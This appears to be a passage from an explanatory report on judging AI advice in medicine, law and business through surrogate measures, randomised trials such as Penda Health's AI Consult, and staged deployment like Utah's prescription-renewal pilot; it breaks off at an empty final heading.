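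An early measure may also improve on average while the late outcome gets worse, if the measure improves for low-risk people and worsens for high-risk people. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a change to an online service that makes loyal users much more active but slightly discourages those already likely to cancel. Average activity rises, but more people leave. Similarly, suppose an AI system's care plans lower blood pressure by 10 points in 900 low-risk patients, whose strokes fall from 9 to 8, and raise it by 5 points in 100 high-risk patients, whose strokes rise from 20 to 25. Average pressure falls by 8.5 points, but total strokes rise from 29 to 33.

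To guard against such failures, researchers compare many trials and check whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts lower LDL cholesterol as evidence of fewer heart attacks and strokes. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) write in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* that the agency has no comparable basis for accepting the distance a patient can walk in six minutes, which drug companies use in trials for several rare diseases. An AI model's prediction of a patient's outcome can also serve as a surrogate, but accurate prediction alone does not make it valid, according to *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026).

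### Combining early measures into an index

Several early measures together may capture more of a treatment's effect than any one of them. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine such measures in *The Surrogate Index*, using two datasets. The historical dataset records both early measures and late outcomes. The new study records early measures for treated and untreated people, whose late outcomes are still unknown.

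The researchers first use the historical data to predict the late outcome:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

E means "average", s stands for the early measures and x for background facts such as age. The prediction μ is the surrogate index. They then calculate it for everyone in the new study and compare the two groups:

estimated effect = E[μ(S, X) | treated] − E[μ(S, X) | untreated]

This simple comparison works if chance decided who received the treatment. Otherwise the researchers also have to adjust for differences in background. The estimate equals the true long-term effect under three assumptions:

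1. Unconfoundedness: apart from recorded differences in background, the treated and untreated groups were alike before treatment. Random assignment ensures this on average.
2. Surrogacy: the early measures meet Prentice's criterion.
3. Comparability: people with the same early measures and background have the same late outcomes, on average, in the new study as in the historical data.

Athey and colleagues use advertising to show why relying on a single early measure is risky. In historical data on informative adverts, people who click are more likely to buy. But a misleading advert attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product, so an index based only on clicks would overestimate sales. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website would reduce the error. Even a long list of measures may miss something, such as motivation, that affects both early and late results. *The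 Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a variant of the method for that problem.

### A test on nine years of employment records

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-assistance programme for welfare recipients in California. A trial in Riverside in the late 1980s had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Researchers already had outcomes for the next nine years, which showed that the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

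Athey and colleagues set that answer aside and tried to recover it from Riverside's early results. Their historical data covered 13,725 people from three other places in California. The table shows the estimated effect on employment in percentage points.

| Quarters of early data | Effect so far | Nine-year effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
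| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After six quarters, the index was close to the true figure. The early gain faded, so anyone who assumed it would last would have predicted almost twice the real effect.

The task was easier than it sounds because the nine-year average includes the first six quarters, which alone contribute about 2 of the 6.4 points. The comparability assumption also failed a statistical test, because people in Riverside later worked slightly less than people elsewhere with the same early records and background. Without the comparability assumption, the six-quarter data would be consistent with any effect from −7.6 to 19.4 points, and without the surrogacy assumption, with any effect from −18.6 to 12.4. The index worked here, but the assumptions could not have guaranteed that in advance. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a library of indices that have matched late outcomes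 in several studies.

### A contract assistant and a playbook

A law firm could apply the same method to contracts. Suppose it has a playbook that sets out the wording its lawyers should use and the concessions they may make. In its old files, clauses that followed the playbook led to disputes 4 per cent of the time, and other clauses did so 7 per cent of the time. The firm randomly assigns new contracts to lawyers with or without an AI assistant. The assistant raises the share of clauses that follow the playbook from 60 to 80 per cent.

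The predicted dispute rate is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 7 = 5.2 per cent without the assistant and 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 7 = 4.6 per cent with it.

The surrogate requires fewer cases and gives results years sooner. The formula for comparing two rates puts the required sample at about 80 contracts per group to detect the rise in playbook use, and about 20,000 per group to detect the predicted fall in disputes directly.

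The prediction assumes that a clause that follows the playbook is equally safe whoever wrote it. But lawyers may have had good reasons to depart from the playbook. For example, if a customer's payroll depends on the supplier's software, the standard liability cap may be so low that the customer fights it. Suppose the assistant uses the standard wording in such contracts anyway, and 12 per cent of them lead to disputes.

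| Clauses | Share of all clauses | Predicted dispute rate | Actual dispute rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would follow the playbook without the assistant | 60% | 4% | 4% |
| Follow it only because of the assistant | 20% | 4% | 12% |
| Still depart from it | 20% | 7% | 7% |
| **All clauses** | **100%** | **4.6%** | **6.2%** |

With the assistant, more clauses follow the playbook, yet the dispute rate rises from 5.2 to 6.2 per cent. Prentice's criterion fails because clauses that follow the playbook lead to disputes 6 per cent of the time with the assistant and 4 per cent without it. The assistant increases disputes whenever the clauses it changes end up with a dispute rate above 7 per cent, their rate before the change.

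The firm can reduce the risk by recording what kind of deal each contract covers and counting playbook wording as a success only where the playbook applies. This works only if the old files record why lawyers departed from the playbook, and many lawyers will not have written that down.

### Early measures in medicine, law and business

| Early measure | Late outcome | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
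| LDL cholesterol | Heart attacks and strokes | Strong enough for full FDA approval |
| Blood pressure | Heart attacks and strokes | Large trials, including SPRINT, though drugs differ |
| Six-minute walk | Survival and lasting disability | Not validated |
| Early customer data | Revenue over 18 months | Close match in a published test |
| Rulings on early motions | Judgment or settlement | A firm can compare them with its closed cases |
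| Milestones of a new venture | Long-run profit | A board can compare them with its past ventures |

Even blood pressure readings don't show everything a drug does. In 2000 the large American trial ALLHAT stopped giving patients doxazosin because those taking it developed heart failure about twice as often as patients on an older drug, although their blood pressure was only slightly higher. A hospital can therefore use blood pressure readings to check a care plan that relies on well-studied drugs, but the readings are weaker evidence about an unusual plan.

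In a lawsuit, a judge may rule early on whether a claim can proceed. That ruling can improve a forecast of how the case will end, but it may concern a different question. A judge who lets the customer's claim against the software supplier proceed has not decided whether the liability cap is reasonable. A separate early ruling on the cap would be much better evidence. Both rulings require a dispute, so neither helps the supplier when it signs the contract.

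For the Polish subsidiary, the board can turn the memo's assumptions into *milestones* before it enters the market. If the memo assumes that accountants will recommend the software, a milestone could be 40 paying customers by the ninth month, at least half of them referred by accountants. The board should also set a stopping condition in advance, such as ending the project if there are fewer than 15 customers by then. Managers who set these numbers later will be tempted to choose ones they have already met.

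How well a milestone predicts success depends on how often eventual successes and failures reach it. Suppose half of ventures eventually succeed, and 80 per cent of the successes and 40 per cent of the failures reach the milestone. The chance of success is then 67 per cent for a venture that reaches it and 25 per cent for one that does not. If managers reach the milestone by offering steep discounts, failures may reach it as often as successes, in which case it does not help predict success.

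Online companies have tested early business measures much more often than a board can. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most agreed that changes that help in the short run rarely do harm in the long run. The paper cites a Netflix analysis, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), in which decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95 per cent of experiments. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from an index using only the first month of data matched those based on 18 months of actual revenue.

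The exceptions matter for advice. When Facebook stopped filtering out clickbait and similar content for some users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. The experts also agreed that an index works only for the kind of change it was built on. One described a company that finds that users active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 well. Two months is also short compared with the eight years of a market entry. And companies seldom run long experiments on changes that looked bad at first.

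Rubric scores and expert ratings are surrogates too. In a Kenyan trial, experts rated AI-assisted care more highly, but patients' outcomes did not improve. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) asks when a company can rely on such scores to release a change to an AI product. Under his rule, the company releases a change if the probability that it does no good, given its score, is below a chosen limit. It rejects the change if the probability that it helps is below the limit, and otherwise runs a live experiment.

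Schultzberg gives an invented example of a customer-support system with a strong link between scores and real effects: the scores explain 60 per cent of the variation in the effects. If the company sets the limit at 5 per cent, his formulas allow it to release a change on the score alone only when the score rises by at least 3.8 percentage points. About nine in ten changes would still need a live experiment. In real data from 183 experiments by the website Upworthy, the link was weak, and every change needed a live experiment under his rule.

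### Provisional approval of drugs

In 1992, the FDA created *accelerated approval* in response to the HIV epidemic. It lets the agency approve a drug for a serious condition if an unproven surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial. The FDA can grant full approval if the trial shows a benefit, or withdraw the drug if it doesn't.

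The FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025) lists 333 such approvals up to June 2025. Friends of Cancer Research's *30 years of accelerated approval* used a slightly different count and found 344. Of these, 189 had become full approvals, 45 had been withdrawn and 110 were still open. About 81 per cent of the decided cases ended in full approval, but the final share could be lower if trials of ineffective drugs take longer to finish.

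Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which half of the accelerated approvals granted up to 2021 became full approvals, after a median of 3.2 years. According to *Trends and postmarketing outcomes of accelerated approvals*, the median wait fell from 46 months for 1992–2014 to 34 months for 2015–2025.

Supporters can point to early access to HIV drugs and to the leukaemia drug imatinib. One study estimated that early access to cancer drugs had gained 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 years of life by 2022. But early access can also give patients treatments that may not work. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease at an initial price of $56,000 a year, and three of its outside advisers resigned in protest at the weak evidence.

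Manufacturers also have little reason to hurry once they can sell a drug. In 2022 government inspectors found that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had missed their original completion date. Congress responded that year with a law that lets the FDA require a trial to be under way at approval, speeds up withdrawals and makes manufacturers report progress every 180 days. The FDA now also requires labels to describe the uncertainty about a drug's benefit.

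### Provisional permission for AI advice

A hospital could similarly allow an AI system's care plans based on blood-pressure readings, tell doctors and patients that nobody has shown the plans reduce strokes, and set a deadline for a trial to report its results. The FDA's experience suggests starting that trial before general release. Once everyone can use the system, few patients will agree to join the control group, and doctors in that group may use it anyway.

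The speed at which AI models are replaced is a harder problem. A drug stays chemically the same during its confirmatory trial, but the hospital may want to switch to a newer AI model before the old one's trial ends. It would then have to assume that the effect on blood pressure predicts the effect on strokes in the same way for both models, and CAST shows how dangerous such an assumption can be for a new drug.

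Regulators also accept the uncertainty only because patients are seriously ill and have few alternatives. Patients at a clinic without a doctor are in a similar position, but a supplier who can hire a lawyer has an alternative. The law firm with the playbook would also need about 20,000 contracts in each group to confirm the predicted fall in disputes, so only a company that serves many firms could run the trial.

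Withdrawal needs someone with the power to enforce it, and no regulator approves market-entry memos or contract clauses one by one. A client could instead write an end date into its agreement with the AI company, so that permission lapses unless the results arrive on time. Delay would then hurt the company running the trial. As a further safeguard, Schultzberg recommends that any organisation acting on scores alone keep sending a random share of its decisions to a full experiment, because otherwise it will not notice if the scores stop predicting results.

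The board can enter Poland only once, so it has no equivalent of a confirmatory trial. It can use its milestones to decide when to stop, but they are as unproven as the surrogates in an accelerated approval, and no later study will show whether stopping was right.

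## Randomised trials that follow the consequences

Unlike a board with a single decision to make, a chain of clinics treats thousands of patients, so it can compare AI-assisted care with ordinary care. A *randomised trial* assigns the assistance by chance, so if outcomes later differ by more than luck would explain, the assistance is the cause.

### Why trials randomise the adviser

Randomising individual patients fails if the doctor learns from the tool. A doctor who sees an AI warning about a dose on Monday may remember it on Tuesday, when treating a patient assigned to care without AI. Researchers therefore often randomise doctors or whole institutions in a *cluster-randomised* trial, as *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains.

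Such a trial needs more patients. One doctor's patients share her skills and habits, so 90 of them provide less evidence than 90 patients of 90 different doctors. The sample has to grow by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of patients per doctor, and r measures how alike the outcomes of one doctor's patients are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different doctors' patients) to 1 (identical). If m is 90 and r is only 0.0056, the design effect is 1.5, so a trial that would otherwise need 6,000 patients needs 9,000.

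Randomising whole clinics would also stop doctors from learning from colleagues in the other group who work in the same building, but with only a handful of clinics, the best ones could easily end up in the same group by chance. In a *stepped-wedge* trial, clinics or wards start using the tool in random order until all of them have it. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* sets out such a trial of software that warns of cardiac arrest.

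Researchers also have to compare people by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the tool. In PEACH, a trial of an AI tool for care around surgery, doctors did not use the tool in 26 cases on days when they were supposed to. The analysis counted those cases in the group without the tool, which weakens the protection that randomisation gives, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. If doctors skip the tool when they are rushed, for example, the rushed cases move into the comparison group and the tool looks better than it is.

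### AI Consult's first study

The best evidence on language models and patient outcomes comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most of its patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to review the medical record as the officer fills it in, then shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red signal but can ignore the advice.

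*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given the tool to half the officers at each clinic. For the other half, the tool recorded its warnings without showing them. A panel of 108 physicians then read the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 49 per cent of visits in the AI group, compared with about 57 per cent in the other group.

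Those results come from the last seven weeks. In the first month the tool reduced treatment errors by only 4 per cent, which could have been chance. Officers with the tool left red warnings unresolved in 35 to 40 per cent of visits, about as often as officers who could not see them. Penda then made the tool respond faster, coached the officers and told each of them how they compared with their colleagues. After that, the share of visits with unresolved warnings fell to 20 per cent among officers with the tool and stayed at 40 per cent among those without it.

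The physicians judged only the notes, which the tool had encouraged officers to make longer. The Nigerian study showed that people who read notes may see an improvement that physicians who meet the patients do not. The physicians rating the notes also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). GPT-4.1's ratings of the same notes showed a 21.5 per cent reduction in treatment errors, larger than the physicians found. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because a similar model had already been checking the notes as officers wrote them. OpenAI, which makes both models, funded the study, and several of its employees were co-authors.

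When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8 per cent of the AI group and 4.3 per cent of the others said they did not feel better. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60 per cent of patients did not answer. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also an unreliable guide to the quality of care. Patients prescribed inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so (7.9 per cent) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3 per cent), perhaps because they had received the drugs they expected.

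### The trial with patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, June 2026) reports a cluster-randomised trial that ran from April to July 2025. The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a hospital or other higher-level facility, or suffered harm, such as from a missed diagnosis.

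Research assistants called patients on days 3 and 14. Two physicians from a panel of six then judged separately whether each reported event counted as a failure, and a third decided when they disagreed. The patients, callers and reviewing physicians did not know who had used AI.

| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical officers | 57 with the tool, 49 without | 52 with the tool, 51 without |
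| Visits | 39,849 | 9,691 |
| Rated quality of the notes | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Odds of a better rating 1.74 times as high for diagnosis, 1.71 for treatment plan |
| Patients followed up | 39% | 99% |
| Poor outcomes, with and without the tool | 3.8% and 4.3% not feeling better | 2.2% and 2.0% treatment failure |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If half the diagnoses would otherwise have earned a given rating or better, an odds ratio of 1.74 raises that share to about 64 per cent. The notes clearly improved, but the patients' results did not.

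### Raw and adjusted results that point in opposite directions

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 in the other group, so the raw odds of failure were 8 per cent higher with AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds were 23 per cent lower with AI (an odds ratio of 0.77). In news coverage of the trial, the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw percentages, while NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a 23 per cent decrease in failures.

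The figures can disagree because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and the others saw 401. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
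| Clinic with healthier patients | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) | 24 of 3,000 (0.8%) |
| **Both clinics** | **96 of 4,000 (2.4%)** | **64 of 4,000 (1.6%)** |

AI cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic, but it looks harmful in the combined figures because most patients in the AI group attended the clinic whose patients were sicker. Statisticians call this *Simpson's paradox*. Randomisation makes it unlikely in a large trial, but Penda randomised only 103 officers, who saw very different numbers of patients at each site.

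The adjusted figure was the trial's main result and is probably the fairer comparison, but it is still uncertain. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with AI nearly halving the odds of failure or raising them slightly. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker evidence than 14 independent successes would be, because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

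The trial's best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, so this would mean 2,000 fewer failures annually. The trial neither confirms nor rules out this benefit.

### How many patients a clear answer would take

The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2 to 1 per cent. Detecting a smaller effect requires a far larger trial. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Enrolling that many at this trial's pace would take more than three years.

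The number of patients needed depends on the outcome. The published trial gives a similar figure, more than 100,000, for hospitalisation and death, which affected 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other. The sample-size formula gives a lower number for treatment failure. Detecting a fall as large as the adjusted estimate, from 2.0 to about 1.55 per cent, would take some 27,000 patients, or 40,000 with a design effect of 1.5, which is still four times the size of the actual trial.

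The tool may also have made less difference to care than the ratings suggest. The odds of diagnosing high blood pressure, treating it and using antibiotics correctly did not differ significantly between the groups. Many patients in primary care recover whatever the officer does, and a blood-pressure drug won't prevent a measurable number of strokes within 14 days.

Some officers in the comparison group may already have learned from the tool before the trial, which would shrink the measured difference. One officer in the earlier study wrote that the improvement in notes had had "a ripple effect on non users of AI", and the trial began four days after that study ended, in mostly the same clinics.

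An average can also hide rare but important benefits. One officer told NPR that a yellow signal had led her to check the heart of a four-month-old boy with what looked like a cold, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. A few such cases among thousands of visits would barely change the failure rate, and the harm from missing them might come long after day 14.

### Other medical trials that measured outcomes

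Boussina, Allison and colleagues used a language model to shorten the wait for feedback in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026). American hospitals must report how well they follow a 63-step standard for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They report only a sample of cases, and physicians may hear about their mistakes three or four months later. In the trial, a small model checked every eligible patient's record at discharge. Physicians in one randomly chosen group then received an email, reviewed by sepsis specialists, about what they had missed.

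The 66 emergency physicians treated 301 eligible patients. Care met the standard for 82.9 per cent of patients in the feedback group and 70.1 per cent in the other group. Deaths within 30 days and admissions to intensive care did not differ significantly between the groups, but the trial was too small to show a difference in deaths.

Most of the gain in compliance with the standard came from one step, giving a large dose of fluid. Physicians can meet this requirement by giving the fluid or by recording a good reason to give less, so some of the gain may have been better record-keeping. Boussina and colleagues also cite a review that found no good evidence that meeting the standard improves survival.

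A different kind of AI has been shown to save lives. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), software read hospital patients' heart tracings and warned physicians about those at high risk of dying. The trial randomised 15,965 individual patients, which was reasonable because physicians learn little about one patient from a warning about another. Within 90 days, 3.6 per cent of patients in the warning group had died, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. The warnings mainly benefited patients the software had rated as high risk.

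That software predicts one thing and does not write care plans. Its trial also had an easier outcome to study, because deaths in the comparison group were more than ten times as common as hospitalisations and deaths combined were at Penda.

In mental health, patients can report within weeks whether they feel better, so even small trials can follow the outcome that matters. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* describes a six-week trial that randomly assigned people with anxiety or depression to an AI therapy app or a digital workbook. App users spent 3.8 times as long on the material, but symptoms fell by similar amounts in both groups, so using engagement as a surrogate would have overstated the app's benefit over the workbook. People who chose the app's guided sessions improved more, but they were not randomly assigned to those sessions, so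 the sessions may not have been the reason.

A chatbot's measured benefit also depends on what it is compared with. A 2025 trial by Heinz and colleagues found large improvements from a therapy chatbot, but it compared users with people on a waiting list, which is an easier test than comparing them with people using a workbook. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, a review of such trials, concludes that robust evidence for language models is still lacking.

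Many other studies of AI advice in medicine use only written cases. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, for example, randomised 92 physicians but scored their answers to five invented cases. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* found 14 studies of decision support, all of which used written cases or simulation.

In 2025, 98 patients in Boston talked to AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, before seeing their doctor. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, the clinicians supervising the conversations never had to stop one for safety reasons. The study had no comparison group, but Portfolio's *Meglepő klinikai vizsgálat* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says Google has since begun a nationwide American trial comparing AI-assisted visits with ordinary ones.

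### An AI adviser for small businesses

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, published in 2023 by Nicholas Otis and colleagues, describes a well-known trial of business advice, also in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned 640 small-business owners to receive either a standard business guide or an AI mentor that answered questions over WhatsApp using GPT-4. They then tracked the owners' revenue and profit for five months.

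On average, the mentor made no difference. But businesses that were doing well at the start gained about 15 per cent, and those doing badly lost about 8 per cent. An early version of the paper suggested that struggling owners had asked for help with harder problems.

The same mentor helped one group of business owners and apparently harmed another, partly because the result depended on what the owners asked and did. Someone who rated the mentor's messages without following the businesses could have missed this difference, and the average alone would have hidden it. However, splitting a trial into groups can produce false patterns by chance, so the finding needs repeating, preferably with a newer model.

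In the best-known experiment with professional consultants, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave 758 Boston Consulting Group employees invented business tasks and graded their answers, but did not follow any businesses. GPT-4 improved the answers to most tasks, but on one problem designed to be beyond its abilities, consultants who used it were less likely to be right.

No published trial appears to have randomised AI advice on a decision as large as entering a new country. Researchers would need hundreds of companies willing to be randomly assigned to enter a new market with or without AI advice, and would then have to wait years to see the effect on profits. A small shop's weekly decisions about prices and stock, by contrast, affect its income within months.

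### AI-assisted legal work

The legal trials measure the work itself. In 2023, Jonathan Choi, Amy Monahan and Daniel Schwarcz ran an early trial in which 60 law students did four legal tasks, some with GPT-4 and some without. AI made the students much faster, cutting the time needed to draft a contract by about a third, but it improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently.

In a larger trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and a different group of colleagues gave 127 law students six tasks and randomly varied whether each student used OpenAI's o1-preview model, Vincent AI (a legal research tool that retrieves real sources) or no AI. Both tools improved the quality of work on most tasks and raised productivity, by up to 140 per cent on one task. Students using o1-preview also produced more invented material than students without AI, while those using Vincent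 produced about the same amount.

The graders assessed the documents within weeks. They could say that a letter was more persuasive, but no real opponent received it and no judge ruled on it. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned lawyers to use AI and then followed their clients' cases to a result.

Earlier trials of human legal help show that such a study is possible. James Greiner, Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak and Jonathan Hennessy (2013) randomly offered some Massachusetts tenants facing eviction full representation by a lawyer, while others received only limited help. About two-thirds of the first group kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the second. With a difference that large, the sample-size formula requires only about 30 cases in each group. But Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) found that offers of help from law students did not clearly improve people's chances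 of winning unemployment benefit appeals. Few experts could have predicted which kind of help would work.

A legal aid office could repeat the eviction trial with an AI tool, since courts decide many eviction cases within months. The supplier's liability cap is much harder to study this way, because so few reach a judge.

### When the tested model is out of date

AI Consult's trial enrolled its first patients in April 2025, and its results were published 14 months later. It used GPT-4o, which Penda had chosen before stronger models were available. The sepsis trial used a model that was almost two years old when the results came out. A hospital choosing a system today can fairly object that neither trial tested one it would buy. Agweyu and colleagues accept this objection and call their results a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what AI can do.

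One reply is that a trial tests both a model and how people use it. AI Consult's reduction in treatment errors grew from 4 to 13 per cent while the underlying model stayed the same. The improvement may be partly chance, since the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap. But faster responses and coaching would probably help with a newer model too. An earlier version of the tool, which officers had to click a button to open, was used in only about 60 per cent of visits.

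Physicians reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red warnings and considered 92 per cent mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers fully followed only 19.5 per cent and ignored 23 per cent. In these cases, the advice was usually good enough already, so a better model would have helped only if officers had been more willing to act on it. The figures don't show how many problems GPT-4o missed, and a newer model might catch more of those.

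Workflow effects may not last either. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* reports that clinicians in an emergency department used an AI tool steadily less over four weeks. The coaching at Penda lasted only seven weeks in the first study, so nobody knows whether officers would still heed the warnings after a year. A newer model could also change the workflow, for example by questioning patients before the visit, as AMIE does.

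A hospital can partly avoid the problem by randomising officers to a service that always uses the latest approved model. The result would then apply to the service, including its upgrades. It would not show which version helped, and averaging results across versions could mask the harm from a bad upgrade halfway through.

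## Tracking outcomes after deployment

A hospital that adopts an AI tool after a successful trial may use it for years while its staff, patients and models change. A board that follows a strategy memo has no trial to rely on. Both can still learn from the outcomes if they record enough detail when they make the decision.

In each round of follow-up, the organisation records the advice, any probability given with it, the exact model version and what people did with the advice. It also sets a review date and defines what will count as failure. On that date, someone collects the result and compares it with the forecast. The organisation then keeps, changes or withdraws the tool.

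### A record for the market-entry memo

The invented example below shows how the board might fill in such a record for its Polish subsidiary. It would complete the first eight rows on the day of the vote and the last three at the first review.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Advice | Open a subsidiary in Warsaw and sell payroll software through accountants |
| Model | Name, version number, date, instructions and documents supplied, with the full answer saved |
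| Stated probabilities | 70% for 40 paying customers by month 9; 40% for a profit in year 3 |
| Main assumption | A sales team of four |
| What the board did | Entered, but paid for a sales team of two |
| Rejected option | Spend the money on winning British customers |
| Review dates | Month 9 and the end of year 3 |
| Failure condition | Fewer than 15 paying customers at month 9 |
| Result at month 9 | 22 customers, nine of them referred by accountants |
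| Comparison | Fewer than 40 customers, but with half the assumed sales team; failure condition not met |
| Action | Continue, and ask for a new forecast based on two salespeople |

The model made the first forecast for a team of four, which the company never hired. Without the row on what the board did, a later reader would count that forecast as a miss. The finance department should collect the result, because the subsidiary's manager has an interest in how it looks. The saved documents also help later reviewers avoid outcome bias.

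Even a fairly judged miss is weak evidence against a model, since three in ten events forecast at 70 per cent should fail to happen. A company that collects 20 such forecasts could set a rule in advance, such as withdrawing the model if ten or fewer of the events happen. If the forecasts are independent, a well-calibrated model would be withdrawn by chance about 5 per cent of the time. A model whose "70 per cent" events happen only half the time would still be kept about 41 per cent of the time.

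### Silent running

Before anyone relies on a tool, an organisation can run it on live cases and hide its answers from the people who make the decisions. Developers call this silent running or shadow mode. For example, a hospital might have a model write a care plan for every new patient for three months while doctors work as usual, then compare the model's plans with the doctors'.

In a silent run, the model assesses current cases but doctors don't see its advice, so they can't defer to it. The results also can't leak to the model, as they can in a backtest, because they don't exist yet. A silent run also shows whether the model receives the records it needs. Penda Health did something similar in Kenya, where its tool recorded warnings but hid them from half of the clinical officers.

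However, the patients' outcomes result from the doctors' plans. If the model would have chosen a different drug, the hospital won't learn how the patient would have done on it, just as a court never learns whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. The test also doesn't show whether doctors would use the model's advice sensibly.

The hospital also has to decide beforehand what to do if the hidden answers include a warning about a lethal dose. It could let a pharmacist who isn't treating the patients read the most serious warnings and step in when necessary. That protects patients, though it changes some of the outcomes the test was meant to measure.

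### Staged autonomy in Utah

*Staged autonomy* gives a tool more freedom as evidence about it accumulates. At first, people approve each answer before it takes effect. Later they check answers afterwards, and finally they check only a sample.

Utah is testing this approach with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions. The system asks patients about side effects, other medicines and changes in their health, then decides whether to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't prescribe new drugs, change doses or renew controlled substances. The pilot began in January 2026 under a contract signed the previous October (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*). The state later set similar stages for a second company, Legion, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

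| Physicians' review | Doctronic | Legion |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pharmacy receives the prescription | First 250 patients | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement |
| Every case, after the prescription is issued | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement |
| A sample | 5 to 10% of renewals each month | A random sample each month |

Fortune (2026) reported that physicians would review Doctronic's first 250 renewals in each category of medicine, and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* also described 250 per class. But the contract refers to 250 patients in total, and the health policy scholar Michelle Mello reads it the same way in *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, published by Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. The system covers about 190 drugs, so 250 patients spread evenly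 would provide little more than one case per drug, which is almost no evidence about any particular blood thinner.

The reviews have not yet led to autonomy. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October, states that a physician still has to approve every renewal. The contract ran for 12 months from October 2025, extendable by up to 12 more, so the first stage took up nearly all of the original term.

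Physicians' objections may have encouraged this caution. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because physicians were still approving every renewal. The letter also makes the second stage conditional on "consistent safety" but sets no numerical threshold.

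### What the first results show

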